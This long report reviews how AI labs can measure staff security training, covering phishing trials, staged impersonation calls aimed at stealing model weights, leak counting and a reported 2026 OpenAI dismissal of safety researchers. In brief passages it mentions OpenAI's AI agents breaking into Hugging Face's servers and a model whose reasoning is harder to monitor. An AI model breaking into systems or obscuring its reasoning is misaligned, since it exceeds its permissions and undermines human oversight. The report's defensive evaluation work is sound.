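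Burke and colleagues (2006), in *Relative Effectiveness of Worker Safety and Health Training Methods*, pooled 95 studies with nearly 21,000 participants. They ranked training methods by how actively trainees took part, from lectures, videos and pamphlets up to hands-on practice. All the methods improved behaviour. With more engaging methods, people learned more, and accidents, illnesses and injuries fell further.

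The two reviews differ partly in which studies they included. Burke and colleagues accepted studies that compared groups without assigning people to them randomly, so some of the drop in injuries may have come from other improvements employers were already making. Robson and colleagues accepted only randomised trials, and also found insufficient evidence that highly engaging sessions beat less engaging ones. Arthur and colleagues, who reviewed training of all kinds, also found that plain lectures on mental skills had a respectable effect on behaviour (0.71). Practice is still a sensible choice for a lab, but a lab that replaces its slides with a game must also measure what staff do afterwards.

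### Evidence from cybersecurity

In a 2025 meta-analysis of cybersecurity training, Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg also found larger effects on the supposed precursors of behaviour, such as knowledge and attitudes, than on behaviour itself. Intentions belong with knowledge here, since researchers measure both with questionnaires. Even some measures of behaviour overstate how well people spot fake messages, because participants know that this is their task. In the trial at UC San Diego Health, where staff did not know they were being tested, those who had recently taken the yearly course did no better against simulated phishing than those who had taken it long before.

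US law requires security training for government employees, yet 53 percent of the government's cyber incidents in 2020 came from employees who broke acceptable-use rules or fell for email attacks. *From Compliance to Impact* (Haney and Lutters, 2023) cites this figure from the government's budget office. It casts doubt on the idea that attendance prevents incidents, although nobody knows what the share would have been without the training.

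The most encouraging organisation-level result comes from South Korea. In *The Utility of Information Security Training and Education on Cybersecurity Incidents*, Kweon and colleagues (2021) found that, among 7,089 organisations, those that spent more time on security training had fewer incidents. Most studies in this field don't combine a large sample with an outcome that employers care about.

This is still a correlation between organisations. A company that pays for many hours of training probably also pays for better email filters and more security staff, and these could account for some or all of the difference. Other distortions would make training look less effective than it is. Some companies start training people because they have just had an incident, and a company with no security staff may report no incidents because nobody is looking for them. Without knowing the size of each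 distortion, one can't tell whether the true effect is larger or smaller than the correlation suggests.

The Korean result makes it harder to argue that security training has no effect. It doesn't show that another hour of slides would prevent anything at a lab, or which employees changed and what they did differently. The incidents that a broad set of businesses reports are also likely to be everyday ones, such as malware, which an employee might prevent by being a little more careful, rather than deliberate thefts by insiders.

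### Why employers keep counting completions

People who run these programmes often want a better measure than completion, so ignorance is not the main reason it remains popular. Haney and Lutters spent a year following the security awareness team at a US government agency that was trying to move from completion rates to changes in behaviour. They visited 14 times, attended events, and interviewed all three team members, two managers and nine other employees. The team ran lunchtime talks and security days, collected feedback after events, and sent simulated phishing messages.

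The study describes well how a team changes its aims, but it can't establish that the agency's staff changed their behaviour. It had no comparison group, and the awareness team itself chose the nine employees, who were probably friendlier to the team than most staff.

Hielscher and Parkin (2024), in *What Keeps People Secure is That They Met The Security Team*, interviewed 15 people in Europe who manage security awareness full time, mostly for large organisations. They saw their goal as getting employees to engage with security, and took positive feedback as a sign of success. But a satisfaction form doesn't test whether meeting the security team keeps people secure. The idea is plausible, because an employee who has met the team may find it easier to call them about something odd. The managers also complained that their organisations gave little recognition to the measures they thought important.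 None of them mentioned a failure of their own, which the researchers attributed to the limits of interviewing people about their own work.

These 15 were unusual in having the time. In US government agencies, about 90 percent of awareness managers do the job part time, and 55 percent spend less than a quarter of their hours on it. Someone with one day a week can export a completion list, but can't design and run a realistic test of the staff. Jayatilaka and colleagues cite a survey of more than 1,500 security professionals in 91 countries, in which fewer than 7 percent said their programme had a framework for measuring its results.

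Incentives also favour the easy measures. Baldwin and colleagues point out that if an employer judges trainers by how well trainees like the course, trainers have little reason to find out what happened afterwards, and may be judged worse for harder training because it is often less pleasant. In the mid-1990s, American companies collected trainees' reactions on over 90 percent of their courses and measured behaviour on about 10 percent. In a 2002 survey, 78 percent of companies used reaction measures. Arthur and colleagues give both 9 and 19 percent for the share that measured behaviour. These figures are old, but the incentives still exist.

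Regulators and auditors add to the pressure when they accept an attendance list as proof. A manager who also measures behaviour does work that nobody required and takes a risk, because the completion rate will be close to 100 percent every year, while the first test of what staff do is likely to produce a poor result that has to be explained to the board.

### What a completion record proves

A completion record shows only that someone using an employee's account reached the end of the course on a given date. It does not measure her behaviour, or even show that she paid attention or took the course herself, since a colleague or an AI agent running in her browser could have finished it for her.

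Comparing staff who completed a course with staff who did not gives weak evidence that the course worked. Jayatilaka and colleagues list one such comparison, of how the two groups respond to simulated phishing, among the measures already in use. The people who skip a compulsory course are not a random sample. They may be the busiest staff or the most careless, and either might click on simulated phishing links more often than their colleagues even if the course taught nothing.

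Completion records also help a lab in court. US trade-secret law protects information only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and a lab that sues a former employee for taking its model-training methods can use the records to help show that it did. The records make it hard for the employee to argue that nobody told her the rule. Labs have good reason to keep collecting them, since a signature matters more than a change in behaviour for this purpose.

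The most useful part of a completion record may be the list of people who have not taken the course. A lab with 2,000 staff and a completion rate of 98 percent has 40 such people. If 10 of them are among the 200 who can reach the model weights, the rate in that group, which matters most, is 95 percent, and the security team can contact those 10 directly. If contractors and new hires are missing from the list of assigned staff, the rate can reach 100 percent without them, so someone should check that list against the list of accounts that can open protected files.

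## Turning a threat into behaviours that can be counted

When a lab stops relying on completion records, its evaluator does better to start from the harm, work out what an employee could do to prevent it, and only then choose a way to observe that behaviour. Otherwise the lab may be tempted to count whatever its software already logs. Companies that send simulated phishing messages, for instance, get a click rate with no extra work, and it easily becomes their measure of security.

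### The five steps

1. Write the harm as a sequence of events, with somebody doing something in each. "Loss of model weights" is too vague to work from.
2. Mark the events at which an employee's action would stop the sequence or let it continue.
3. Describe each action so exactly that two observers would agree whether it happened.
4. Find where the action leaves a trace, such as a phone log, a support ticket or an entry in the access records.
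5. Check that training could change the action, and that no technical control makes it irrelevant.

Evaluators are most likely to skimp on describing the behaviour exactly. "Stays alert to impersonation" is useless because two observers will disagree about it. "Rings the colleague back on the number in the company directory before changing any access" is much better, and a lab can measure how well observers agree on it. Suppose two people separately read the notes of 100 staged calls and mark whether the employee verified the caller. Each marks 87 calls as verified, and they agree on 86 of the 100. Two people who each marked 87 calls at random would agree on about 77. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been. Here that is 8.6 divided by 22.6, or 0.38, which is poor, so the evaluator should rewrite the description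 before counting anything.

### A worked example: the caller who poses as a colleague

The harm is that an outsider copies the weights of an unreleased model. He learns from public sources who works on it. He phones an employee who can grant access, poses as a colleague, and asks her to add an account to the group that can read the weights. She adds it, and he logs in, finds the files and copies them out of the company's network. If she refuses, he tries someone else.

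Staff can do little about the research he does beforehand, since their names are on papers and professional profiles. Once he calls, the employee can check who he is through a channel he did not supply, and she can refuse his request. Whether or not she complied, she can report the call. If she does so quickly, the security team can warn the others on his list or close the account before he finishes copying.

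Reporting deserves as much attention as refusing. Suppose the outsider will call up to 20 employees, each with a 5 percent chance of granting his request. If nobody reports him, the chance that at least one employee grants it is 64 percent. Halving each employee's chance of granting it lowers this to 40 percent. If each employee's chance stays at 5 percent, but half of those who refuse also report the call and a report ends the attack before the next call, his chance of success falls to about 10 percent. This assumes that employees respond independently and that the security team acts at once, so a real lab would gain less.

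The evaluator then arranges staged calls and measures each behaviour as a share of the calls in which an employee heard the request.

| Behaviour | Numerator | Time window |
|---|---|---|
| Verify by a second channel | Calls after which the employee contacted the named colleague, using the company directory, before granting or refusing | Until she grants or refuses, at most one working day |
| Refuse | Calls after which she granted no access and gave out no credentials | One working day |
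| Report | Calls that she reported to the security team, by any route | One working day |
| Report quickly | Calls that she reported within 15 minutes of hanging up | 15 minutes |

The verification rate should be calculated over all calls, including those where the employee refused outright and had no need to check. Training may change who refuses outright, so excluding those employees could make the groups before and after the course impossible to compare. Including them makes the verification rate understate how careful people are, so the evaluator should read it beside the refusal rate. The reporting rate should also include employees who granted the request, because the most useful report comes from someone who realises an hour later that she let a stranger in.

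Average reporting time would be a misleading measure of speed. Suppose 20 of 100 employees report the call before the course, all after 10 minutes. After the course, the same 20 take 10 minutes and another 20 take an hour. The average worsens from 10 minutes to 35, although twice as many people report.

The length of the quick window should depend on how fast data can leave the lab's network. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it out at 5 gigabits per second takes an intruder about 27 minutes, so a report within 15 minutes leaves time to act. If the lab caps outgoing traffic at 100 megabits per second, copying takes about 22 hours, and a window of an hour or more would be enough.

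Existing systems record three of the four behaviours. The phone system logs the call to the colleague, and the security team's tickets show the time of each report. Refusal shows up only as the absence of an access change, so the tester has to write down what the employee said. Recording the tester's call would be more reliable, but California generally requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, so a lab there would need staff to consent well in advance.

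The last step is to check whether training can change the behaviour and whether existing controls affect its importance. A course can teach people to ring back only if the directory lists working numbers and colleagues answer them. If not, the lab should fix that first. Controls can also change which behaviour matters. If the system requires a second person's approval before anyone joins the group, deceiving one employee is not enough, so the evaluator should test whether the second approver looks at the request or just clicks. If staff log in with physical security keys, a test in which the caller asks for a login code measures a harmless mistake.

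### What makes a measure good

A measure has to be linked to the harm and produce enough events to count. A lab may learn of one real phone impersonation attempt in a year, or none, but it can stage several hundred calls. Screen-locking happens even more often, but it is a poor measure here because it has almost nothing to do with phone impersonation.

A measure should also be hard to improve without improving security. The share of staff who refuse a staged request does not meet this standard on its own, because whoever runs the exercise can raise it by making the caller less convincing, and staff can raise it by refusing everybody. A lab whose employees turn down 98 percent of staged callers and 30 percent of their real colleagues has mostly made itself slower, and people will soon find ways around the rule. Evaluators should therefore keep the difficulty of staged requests fixed and also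 count the genuine requests that staff wrongly refused or reported. The first person to recognise an exercise may also warn the whole team. The lab would want this in a real attack, but it spoils the remaining test calls, so the evaluator should spread them across teams and note when word got out.

Finally, a measure has to be fair to people in different jobs. Suppose ten help-desk staff handle 300 staged requests and wrongly grant 6, while 100 researchers receive 20 and wrongly grant 2. The help desk's error rate is 30 times higher per person but five times lower per request, at 2 percent against 10. The evaluator should use the rate per request, and should still compare help-desk staff with other help-desk staff, because researchers get different kinds of requests.

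### Proxy measures and how to validate them

Every measure in the table above is a proxy, something frequent and countable that stands in for a rare event such as a theft of weights. A proxy can improve while the outcome it stands in for gets worse. Doctors used to give heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with many irregular beats died more often. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, a large American study of the late 1980s, found that two of these drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but patients taking them died more often than patients on a placebo.

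Employees who never fall for staged calls may be careful people who would also resist a real attacker. But a course might teach everyone else to recognise the style of the staged calls. The refusal rate would then rise, but a real attacker with a different style would succeed as often as before.

A lab therefore needs to check whether the proxy predicts something closer to the harm, and whether training that improves the proxy also improves that harder outcome. Real thefts are too rare to use for the first check, but a lab can hire skilled outsiders to spend weeks trying to reach a harmless dummy file, and see whether teams with high report rates in the staged calls also catch these intruders sooner. For the second check, the lab gives the course to some teams chosen at random and later sends the outsiders against all of them. If report rates rose in the trained teams but the intruders got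 as far as they did against the untrained teams, the course only taught staff to pass the exercise.

The second check is expensive, and few labs have enough teams to get a clear answer from it. Labs could pool results through an industry body if they were willing to tell each other how often their staff let unauthorised people in.

### What counts as a leak

Labs also want to count leaks directly, but the word "leak" covers very different events. A workable definition is an event in which restricted information reaches someone whom neither the company nor the law authorises to have it. Labs should count attempts separately. The recorder in OpenAI's conference room may be an attempt, since nobody has said publicly whether a recording reached anyone.

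| Event | What distinguishes it | What a good course should do to the count |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | The employee knowingly takes restricted material for her own use or for somebody else's | Lower it, mainly because colleagues notice |
| Careless exposure | Restricted material gets out and the employee did not intend it | Lower it, while raising the share that staff report themselves |
| Unauthorised talk to the press | The employee knowingly gives a journalist restricted information, and no law protects the disclosure | Lower it |
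| Protected disclosure to authorities | The employee tells a regulator or another body named in law about a danger or a breach | Nothing; it does not belong in a count of leaks |

The exclusion matters because the law protects such disclosures, and because if a lab counted calls to regulators, a course that frightened staff out of making them would look like a success. The company a disclosure concerns should not be the only one to decide whether the law protects it.

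### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A spokesperson said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

The inquiry reportedly began when OpenAI tried to trace the source of a press leak. In September The Information had published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design was said to make its reasoning harder for people to follow. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, adds that the company suspected the three of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Security staff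 asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, which OpenAI considered unapproved, though it said this was not the only reason for the dismissals (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits*).

The researchers replied on 8 October with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny being the source of the article and say it damaged their own work. They also describe three quite different acts:

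- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate how its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI development platform. He says that OpenAI told him, verbally, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job" (Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).
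- Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI reasoning open to monitoring. The letter's account is that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

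OpenAI answered the next day that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said the researchers had broken clear policies. The letter describes the rules for the Hugging Face investigation as still "being developed in real time".

The number of leaks depends on that disagreement. If a staff member did give The Information its story, there were two leaks on the researchers' account, the article, from an unknown source, and the email, a careless exposure inside the company that began with an IT failure. If OpenAI also counts Korbak's talks with METR and Balesni's documents, there were four, and the Signal chats might add more. Wang's case is even odder, because under the measures for the staged calls, an employee who reports a slip within minutes counts as a success.

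Outsiders have no good way to choose between these totals. The letter gives details, but its writers chose them and did not mention Signal. OpenAI has described a pattern of misconduct without saying publicly what the conduct was. Both accounts could be partly right, since Korbak may have had good reason to talk to METR and still have used a channel the rules forbade. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded that how much outsiders hear about a safety incident is still up to the lab where it happened.

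OpenAI fired the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that it was not clear what the two had leaked. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

Sharing work with outside experts fits none of the four kinds of event in the table unless somebody has written down who may share what, with whom and by which channel. The dismissed researchers ask OpenAI for such a rule. If the company ran a course on handling information this autumn and settled its rules on outside collaboration a month later, the new rules alone could halve its leak count, even if staff behaved as before.

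A lab can make its counts more reliable by fixing its categories before counting starts and recording the same facts about each event: what the information was, who received it, through which channel and who had approved it. Two people, at least one of them from outside the security team, then classify each event separately, without knowing the employee's name or whether the employee had taken the course. If they can't agree, the lab marks the event as disputed and reports its total with and without disputed events.

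## Testing resistance to phishing and impersonation

A lab has only a handful of leaks to count, and people can classify them in different ways. Simulated phishing gives an evaluator thousands of events a year, each logged automatically, so researchers have been able to test phishing training in large randomised trials. The training has performed poorly in these trials, but many staff report suspicious messages within minutes.

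### What a simulation records

A phishing simulation is a harmless imitation of a fraudulent message, which the employer or a supplier sends to staff without warning. Its pretext, called the lure, might be a document that needs a signature or a change to the holiday rules. Each copy contains a link unique to its recipient, so the software can record who clicked and when. Staff who click usually land on a page that explains their mistake and gives advice, a practice the industry calls embedded training. Many employers also put a button in the email program for reporting suspicious messages to the security team.

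The failure rate is the share of recipients who take the action a simulated attack is designed to prompt, and it depends on which action counts. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,733 employees of a large company who received 117,864 simulated messages in total. They clicked on 5.7 percent of the messages and went on to do something dangerous, such as entering a password, with 4.1 percent. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) found a much wider gap at an American university, where staff clicked on 12.5 percent of messages but submitted their login details for only 3.0 percent of the messages that requested them. A lab should count the action that would do damage on its own systems.

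The logs also contain errors. Email filters follow links to check them, and the software can record these visits as clicks by staff. Some reports never reach the log because the employee phoned the help desk instead of pressing the report button. An evaluator who does not check for these errors may mistake the filter's activity for staff behavior.

### Whether the yearly course helps

The most careful trial took place in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analyses eight monthly phishing simulations sent to 19,789 employees. The yearly security course could be examined because its due date varied by employee, so in any month some staff had just taken it and others had taken it almost a year before.

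Hospital staff who were overdue for the course did no worse than those who had finished it within the past month. Each additional 30 days since the course multiplied the odds of failing by 0.998, which is practically no change. The course could still be useful, because the hospital required everyone to take it, and the comparison would not detect a lesson that people learned once and kept. But an employer who repeats a course every year presumably expects each repeat to have some effect.

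*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) included an untrained control group, which the hospital study lacked. The randomised trial ran from December 2024 to April 2025 and involved 12,511 employees at an American financial technology firm. One group watched video lectures and took a quiz, a second did the same and then practised on sample messages, and the control group got no training until after the test. In the test, each person received one simulated phishing message. The failure rate was 10.6 percent after lectures, 10.4 percent after lectures with practice and 9.8 percent with no training. The reporting rates were 9.5, 9.9 and 8.9 percent, respectively. All of these differences could be due to chance.

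The paper's title overstates what its data show. The firm had to train nearly everyone to meet its legal obligations, so the control group had only 462 people. With a group that small, the result is compatible with training having cut the failure rate by about 2 points or raised it by about 3.5, or anything in between. There was also a hint that training's effect was about 9 points better for the hardest messages than for easy ones. Rozema and Davis count this pattern as non-significant, although its p-value of 0.014 would pass the usual threshold of 0.05. The pattern rests on the same small control group, and a lab that worries mainly about skilled attackers would want it tested again.

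Early data can overstate the effect of training. *Does Phishing Training Work?*, a poster apparently from a first stage of the same project with about 4,000 staff, found that interactive training had raised reporting by 37 percent. In the full sample, the gain was 11 percent and could easily have been due to chance.

### Whether training after a click helps

Embedded training reduced failures at the hospital, but only slightly. The hospital randomly divided its staff into five groups of about 3,950. When people in the control group clicked, they saw only an error page. The other four groups saw a page of general advice, a general question-and-answer exercise, or a version of one of these based on the message that had fooled them. The order of the lures varied, but every lure went to some people in all five groups, so differences in how convincing the lures were could not be mistaken for an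 effect of training.

On average, the trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, a relative reduction of about 9.5 percent. Given the number of people tested, this difference was clearly more than chance. The choice of lure made a far bigger difference. A message about resetting an Outlook password caught 1.8 percent of recipients, while one about a change in the holiday policy caught 30.8 percent. On the holiday message, the control group failed 31.0 percent of the time, and the trained groups failed between 29.9 and 32.0 percent of the time.

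Part of the explanation is that most visitors to the training pages didn't finish the material. People completed it in only 24 percent of visits, and more than half of visits ended within ten seconds. Embedded training also reaches only staff who click on a simulated phishing message, about one in ten in a typical month. Over the eight months, 56 percent of staff clicked at least once, including hundreds who avoided seven messages in a row and clicked on the eighth.

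One result looks more hopeful. Staff who finished at least one interactive exercise had 19 percent lower odds of failing later than staff who received exercises but finished none. But people chose whether to finish, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues point out that staff who finished the plain advice page did no better than those who closed it, although the same self-selection should have applied there too. This only partly answers the objection, because finishing the page meant scrolling down and pressing a button, while finishing the exercise meant answering every question. With the general versions, people completed the page 33 percent of the time and the exercise 16 percent, so those who finished the exercise may have been a more careful minority.

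The hospital trial may have understated the effect of training. People in the control group who clicked a strange link saw an error page, which may have taught them something. The trial also measured only clicks, and its participants were nurses, doctors and administrators.

Lain and colleagues got a worse result in a 15-month trial that began in July 2019 at a company active in logistics, finance, transport and IT services. Each participant received eight messages, and half saw a voluntary training page after a dangerous action. That half went on to take 2,730 dangerous actions, 27 percent more than the 2,155 in the half that saw no page. In a questionnaire afterwards, 43 percent of those who remembered the page said that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40 percent took it as a sign that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so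 false reassurance is only a plausible explanation for the increase.

Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, then tried to find out which part of embedded training makes it effective. They followed 4,554 employees of a company in Switzerland who each received three simulated messages over six weeks. Some saw a training page immediately after entering their details, and some got a link to it the next morning. Others got only an email, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. The control group got no response. The table covers only staff who failed at least once and received another message afterwards.

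| What staff received after a failure | Failed two of the three messages | Failed all three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page at once | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Link to the training page the next morning | 13.7% | 0.0% |
| Warning email only | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Warning email and training page at once | 13.3% | 0.7% |

The warning email contained no advice on how to spot a fake, yet it worked about as well as the training page. The researchers also interviewed 25 employees, whose answers were consistent with this result. Most had closed the page as soon as they understood it was a test, and they tended to know the warning signs already. They had clicked because they were working through a full inbox. They valued the periodic reminder.

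If the effect comes from a reminder, it should fade, which may explain why the two trials disagree. The messages in the Swiss trial arrived a few weeks apart, and those in the 15-month trial about two months apart on average. A lab that runs a course in March and a simulation in April is therefore likely to overestimate the course's effect. A second simulation in September would be a fairer test. The groups in the table are small, between 127 and 151 people each, and the reminder always came with either advice or a threat, so nobody has yet properly isolated the effect of the reminder alone.

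### Why weaker designs report larger gains

Most earlier research was more positive. Much of it took place in laboratories, where volunteers set aside time for the training (15 minutes in one study), whereas people at work don't give that kind of attention to a page that interrupts them. In other studies, researchers followed real employees and saw failure rates fall, but had no untrained group for comparison.

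*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) is a recent example of the second kind. In most months of 2024, about 1,300 employees at 20 European companies got one simulated phishing message, and anyone who failed had to complete a short course. The failure rate fell from 8.5 percent in January to an average of 4.2 percent in the last quarter, which Tóth and colleagues attribute to the training. But the study had no untrained group, and failure rates for the 31 messages ranged from 0 to 36 percent, so a slightly easier mix of messages in the last quarter could have produced the whole improvement.

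The paper also reports that about 70 percent of those who failed once never failed again, and presents this as a sign of learning. A similar figure can arise without learning. If everyone received ten messages and had a constant 5.1 percent chance of failing each one (the average for the year), 78 percent of those who failed at least once would have failed exactly once.

The problem is worse when an analyst works from the logs of a normal embedded programme, because only people who clicked get training. Hydari and colleagues examined 17 campaigns at their university from 2016 to 2020, covering 19,341 staff. Those who clicked on one message had a 20.0 percent chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9.3 percent for everyone else. This comparison makes training look harmful, but it doesn't separate the effect of training from a tendency to click that staff already had. A common statistical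 remedy, comparing each employee with their own average, is biased in the other direction. The click raises the employee's average, so with only about ten messages per person, the months around it look better than they were. As a result, clicking and being trained appeared to make the next click 8.8 percentage points less likely.

After correcting for both problems, Hydari and colleagues estimate that a click followed by training raises the chance of the next click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. They conclude that most repeat clicking reflects stable differences between people. Everyone at the university who clicked saw a training page, so they cannot separate the effect of the page from the effect of the click. Some page designs were associated with better results, notably those that asked staff to report phishing messages and those that explained how the message had played on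 their feelings. However, each design was paired with its own lures, which may explain the differences, so the designs would need to be tested in a trial.

The meta-analysis by Prümmer and colleagues, mentioned earlier, measured this gap across 69 studies of cybersecurity training of all kinds. The average effect was 1.02 standard deviations on outcomes such as knowledge and attitudes and 0.36 on behaviour, with an uncertainty range for behaviour from slightly below zero to 0.80.

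### How hard the lure is

The lure matters more than the training, so an evaluator has to control for it. *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) explains the Phish Scale to employers. This method, from the US standards institute NIST, rates a message by combining two judgements about it.

The rater first counts the cues that might reveal a message as phishing. NIST sorts these into five types: errors such as misspellings, technical indicators such as a link that leads somewhere unexpected, flaws in visual presentation, suspicious language and content, and common tactics of fraudsters. The rater then judges premise alignment, which is how well the message's story fits the recipient's work. The fewer the cues and the closer the fit, the harder the message is to detect.

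The financial firm's trial tested the scale on 19 messages. Two security staff rated each message separately, and a third helped resolve disagreements. The failure rate was 7.0 percent for easy messages, 8.7 percent for medium ones and 15.0 percent for hard ones. The ratings therefore predict behaviour, but they are coarse. At the hospital, two messages about staff benefits had failure rates of 7.6 and 30.8 percent. Alignment is also hard for outsiders to judge, because it depends on what a particular team is expecting that week.

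Staff fail less often when test messages are easier, and refuse more often when the caller is less convincing. If the board wants failures below 2 percent, a security manager can reach that target next quarter by sending easier messages. This is harder to do if the lab publishes the difficulty rating beside every failure rate. It also helps to vary the story, since Hydari and colleagues found that people who had clicked were especially likely to click again when the next message used the same persuasion tactics.

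For judging a course, though, a message's difficulty rating matters less than the design of the test. If trained and untrained staff receive the same message in the same week, its difficulty is the same for both groups and doesn't bias the comparison. The scale is useful when a lab wants to track its failure rate over several years, but even then it would be better to hold back a few messages and send them, unchanged, to a new random sample of staff each year.

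### One failure among fifty

An attacker who writes to 50 employees usually needs only one of them to fail, as does the caller who tries up to 20. If each employee fails independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of the 50 fails is 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰. If p is 10 percent, this chance is 99.5 percent. If training cuts p to 8.3 percent, a drop of 1.7 points like the hospital's, the chance is 98.7 percent.

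The gain is larger when the attacker picks fewer people. With five targets, the same improvement lowers the attacker's chance of success from 41 to 35 percent, which is worth having if the training is cheap. With 50 targets, a lab would need a failure rate of about 1.4 percent to cut that chance to one half. None of the trained groups in these trials came close to that rate on a convincing message.

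The calculation assumes that employees decide independently, but in practice they talk to each other. When one of them asks "did you get this too?" or presses the report button, the security team can delete the remaining copies and block the link. The report rate therefore matters as much here as it did with the impostor's calls, and so does the time to first report, measured from when the message is sent until anyone reports it.

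Getting more staff to report phishing messages, and to report them sooner, can matter more than a small cut in failures. In the 15-month trial, staff reported 9 percent of the simulated messages overall, and those who used computers all day reported 22 percent. About a fifth of the reports came within 15 minutes. If reports at a lab came in as quickly, a report rate of 10 percent would give a 64 percent chance that at least one of 50 recipients reported the message within 15 minutes. Doubling the report rate would raise that chance to 87 percent.

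### Staff as detectors

The evidence that staff can do this comes mainly from the same company, which gave about 21,000 employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. Over 15 months they reported thousands of messages and showed no sign of tiring. Of their reports, 68 percent were correct, or 79 percent if reports of spam are counted. False alarms created little work because an automatic system checked the reports first, leaving the security team only about 1.5 a day to examine by hand. In the last five months, the reports exposed 252 real phishing campaigns, which included 28,830 emails.

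Only a minority of the participants, 29 percent, ever reported anything, though. At the university, someone who had reported one simulated message had a 43 percent chance of reporting the next, compared with 4 percent for everyone else. An attacker who writes only to people outside this minority may go unreported, so a lab should check each team's report rate, starting with those with access to the model weights.

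In the financial firm's trial, 17 messages drew both clicks and reports, and the first report came before the first click in nine of them. In those nine, the report typically came about half an hour earlier, which is enough time to prevent clicks only if a person or an automated system acts on it at once. The first report also tends to come sooner when a message goes to more people, because the quickest of 1,000 people is usually faster than the quickest of 20. A lab comparing reporting times between campaigns therefore has to send each campaign to the same number of people.

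It is less clear how to raise the report rate. Training did not raise it at the financial firm. In the Swiss trial, the company promised a box of chocolates for every correctly reported message, and reports did not increase. Some of the interviewed staff disliked the idea of a reward for doing their job. Thanking people looks more promising, since Lain and colleagues found in the 15-month trial that staff who received confirmation of a correct report went on to report more. Part of that difference may come from how they defined the groups, because everyone in the confirmed group had already spotted at least one bad message. A lab could easily test the effect of confirmation by sending it to a random half of those who report.

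The UC San Diego Health trial, the most careful trial of phishing training, did not measure reporting because staff had several ways to report and the logs did not capture them all. It therefore gives labs no evidence about reporting, which may be the outcome that matters most.

### Messages written by AI

All of these trials sent the same text to hundreds or thousands of people. A skilled attacker would rather write to each target about their own work, which used to take a person hours per message. In a 2024 study of 101 volunteers, Fred Heiding and colleagues had an AI system look up each person online and write the message without human help. Of the people who received these messages, 54 percent clicked, the same share as for messages written by human experts, compared with 12 percent for an ordinary mass message. The groups were small, but AI models have improved a great deal since then.

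A phishing message isn't persuasive just because AI wrote it. In a 2025 test by Heiding and Reuters, about 11 percent of 108 older volunteers clicked on messages written by chatbots, which is no more than many phishing templates achieve. The same year Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, reported that its AI agent's lures caused 24 percent more failures than those of its human testers, after causing 31 percent fewer two years earlier. Hoxhunt profits from alarm about AI phishing, but its comparison covers real workplaces and the direction agrees with Heiding's result.

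Rozema and Davis suspect that AI-written phishing messages will make the Phish Scale out of date, because they contain few spelling mistakes or odd phrases to count. That half of the scale would no longer distinguish one message from another. The other half, which rates how well a message fits the recipient's work, would remain useful, and ratings would probably depend mostly on it.

Personalized messages weaken detection more. When one employee reports a template, the security team can search for its copies, and Lain and colleagues counted those 252 campaigns by looking for similar emails. If 50 engineers each receive a different message from a different sender, the first report may not help the team find any of the other 49. An evaluator can measure the loss in detection by sending one group a shared template and another group individual messages with a common hidden marker, then recording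 how many of the remaining messages the security team finds within an hour of the first report. The result depends on the team's tools as much as on the staff.

### Cloned voices and faces

People cannot reliably tell when a voice is synthetic. In the experiments reported in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker's about 80 percent of the time. They recognised a recording as AI-generated only about 60 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. The listeners heard clips of less than 20 seconds and could give them their full attention, which is easier than judging a voice while talking to someone who sounds like a worried colleague.

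The caller can also be automated. In 2024 João Figueiredo and colleagues built one from commercially available AI tools and had 240 participants talk to it in a role-play with invented secrets. It persuaded many of them to give up information they were meant to protect, including some whom the researchers had explicitly warned about such calls. People may guard invented secrets less carefully than real ones, so the study shows that the technique works but not how often it would work on a lab's staff.

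Criminals already use phone calls and faked video to deceive staff. Scattered Spider, a group that reportedly got into the casino company MGM Resorts by phoning its help desk, cost the company an estimated $100 million. In Hong Kong in early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video conference in which the finance chief and several colleagues were fakes. According to the police, he had distrusted the first email, but the video call, which the attackers had set up, reassured him.

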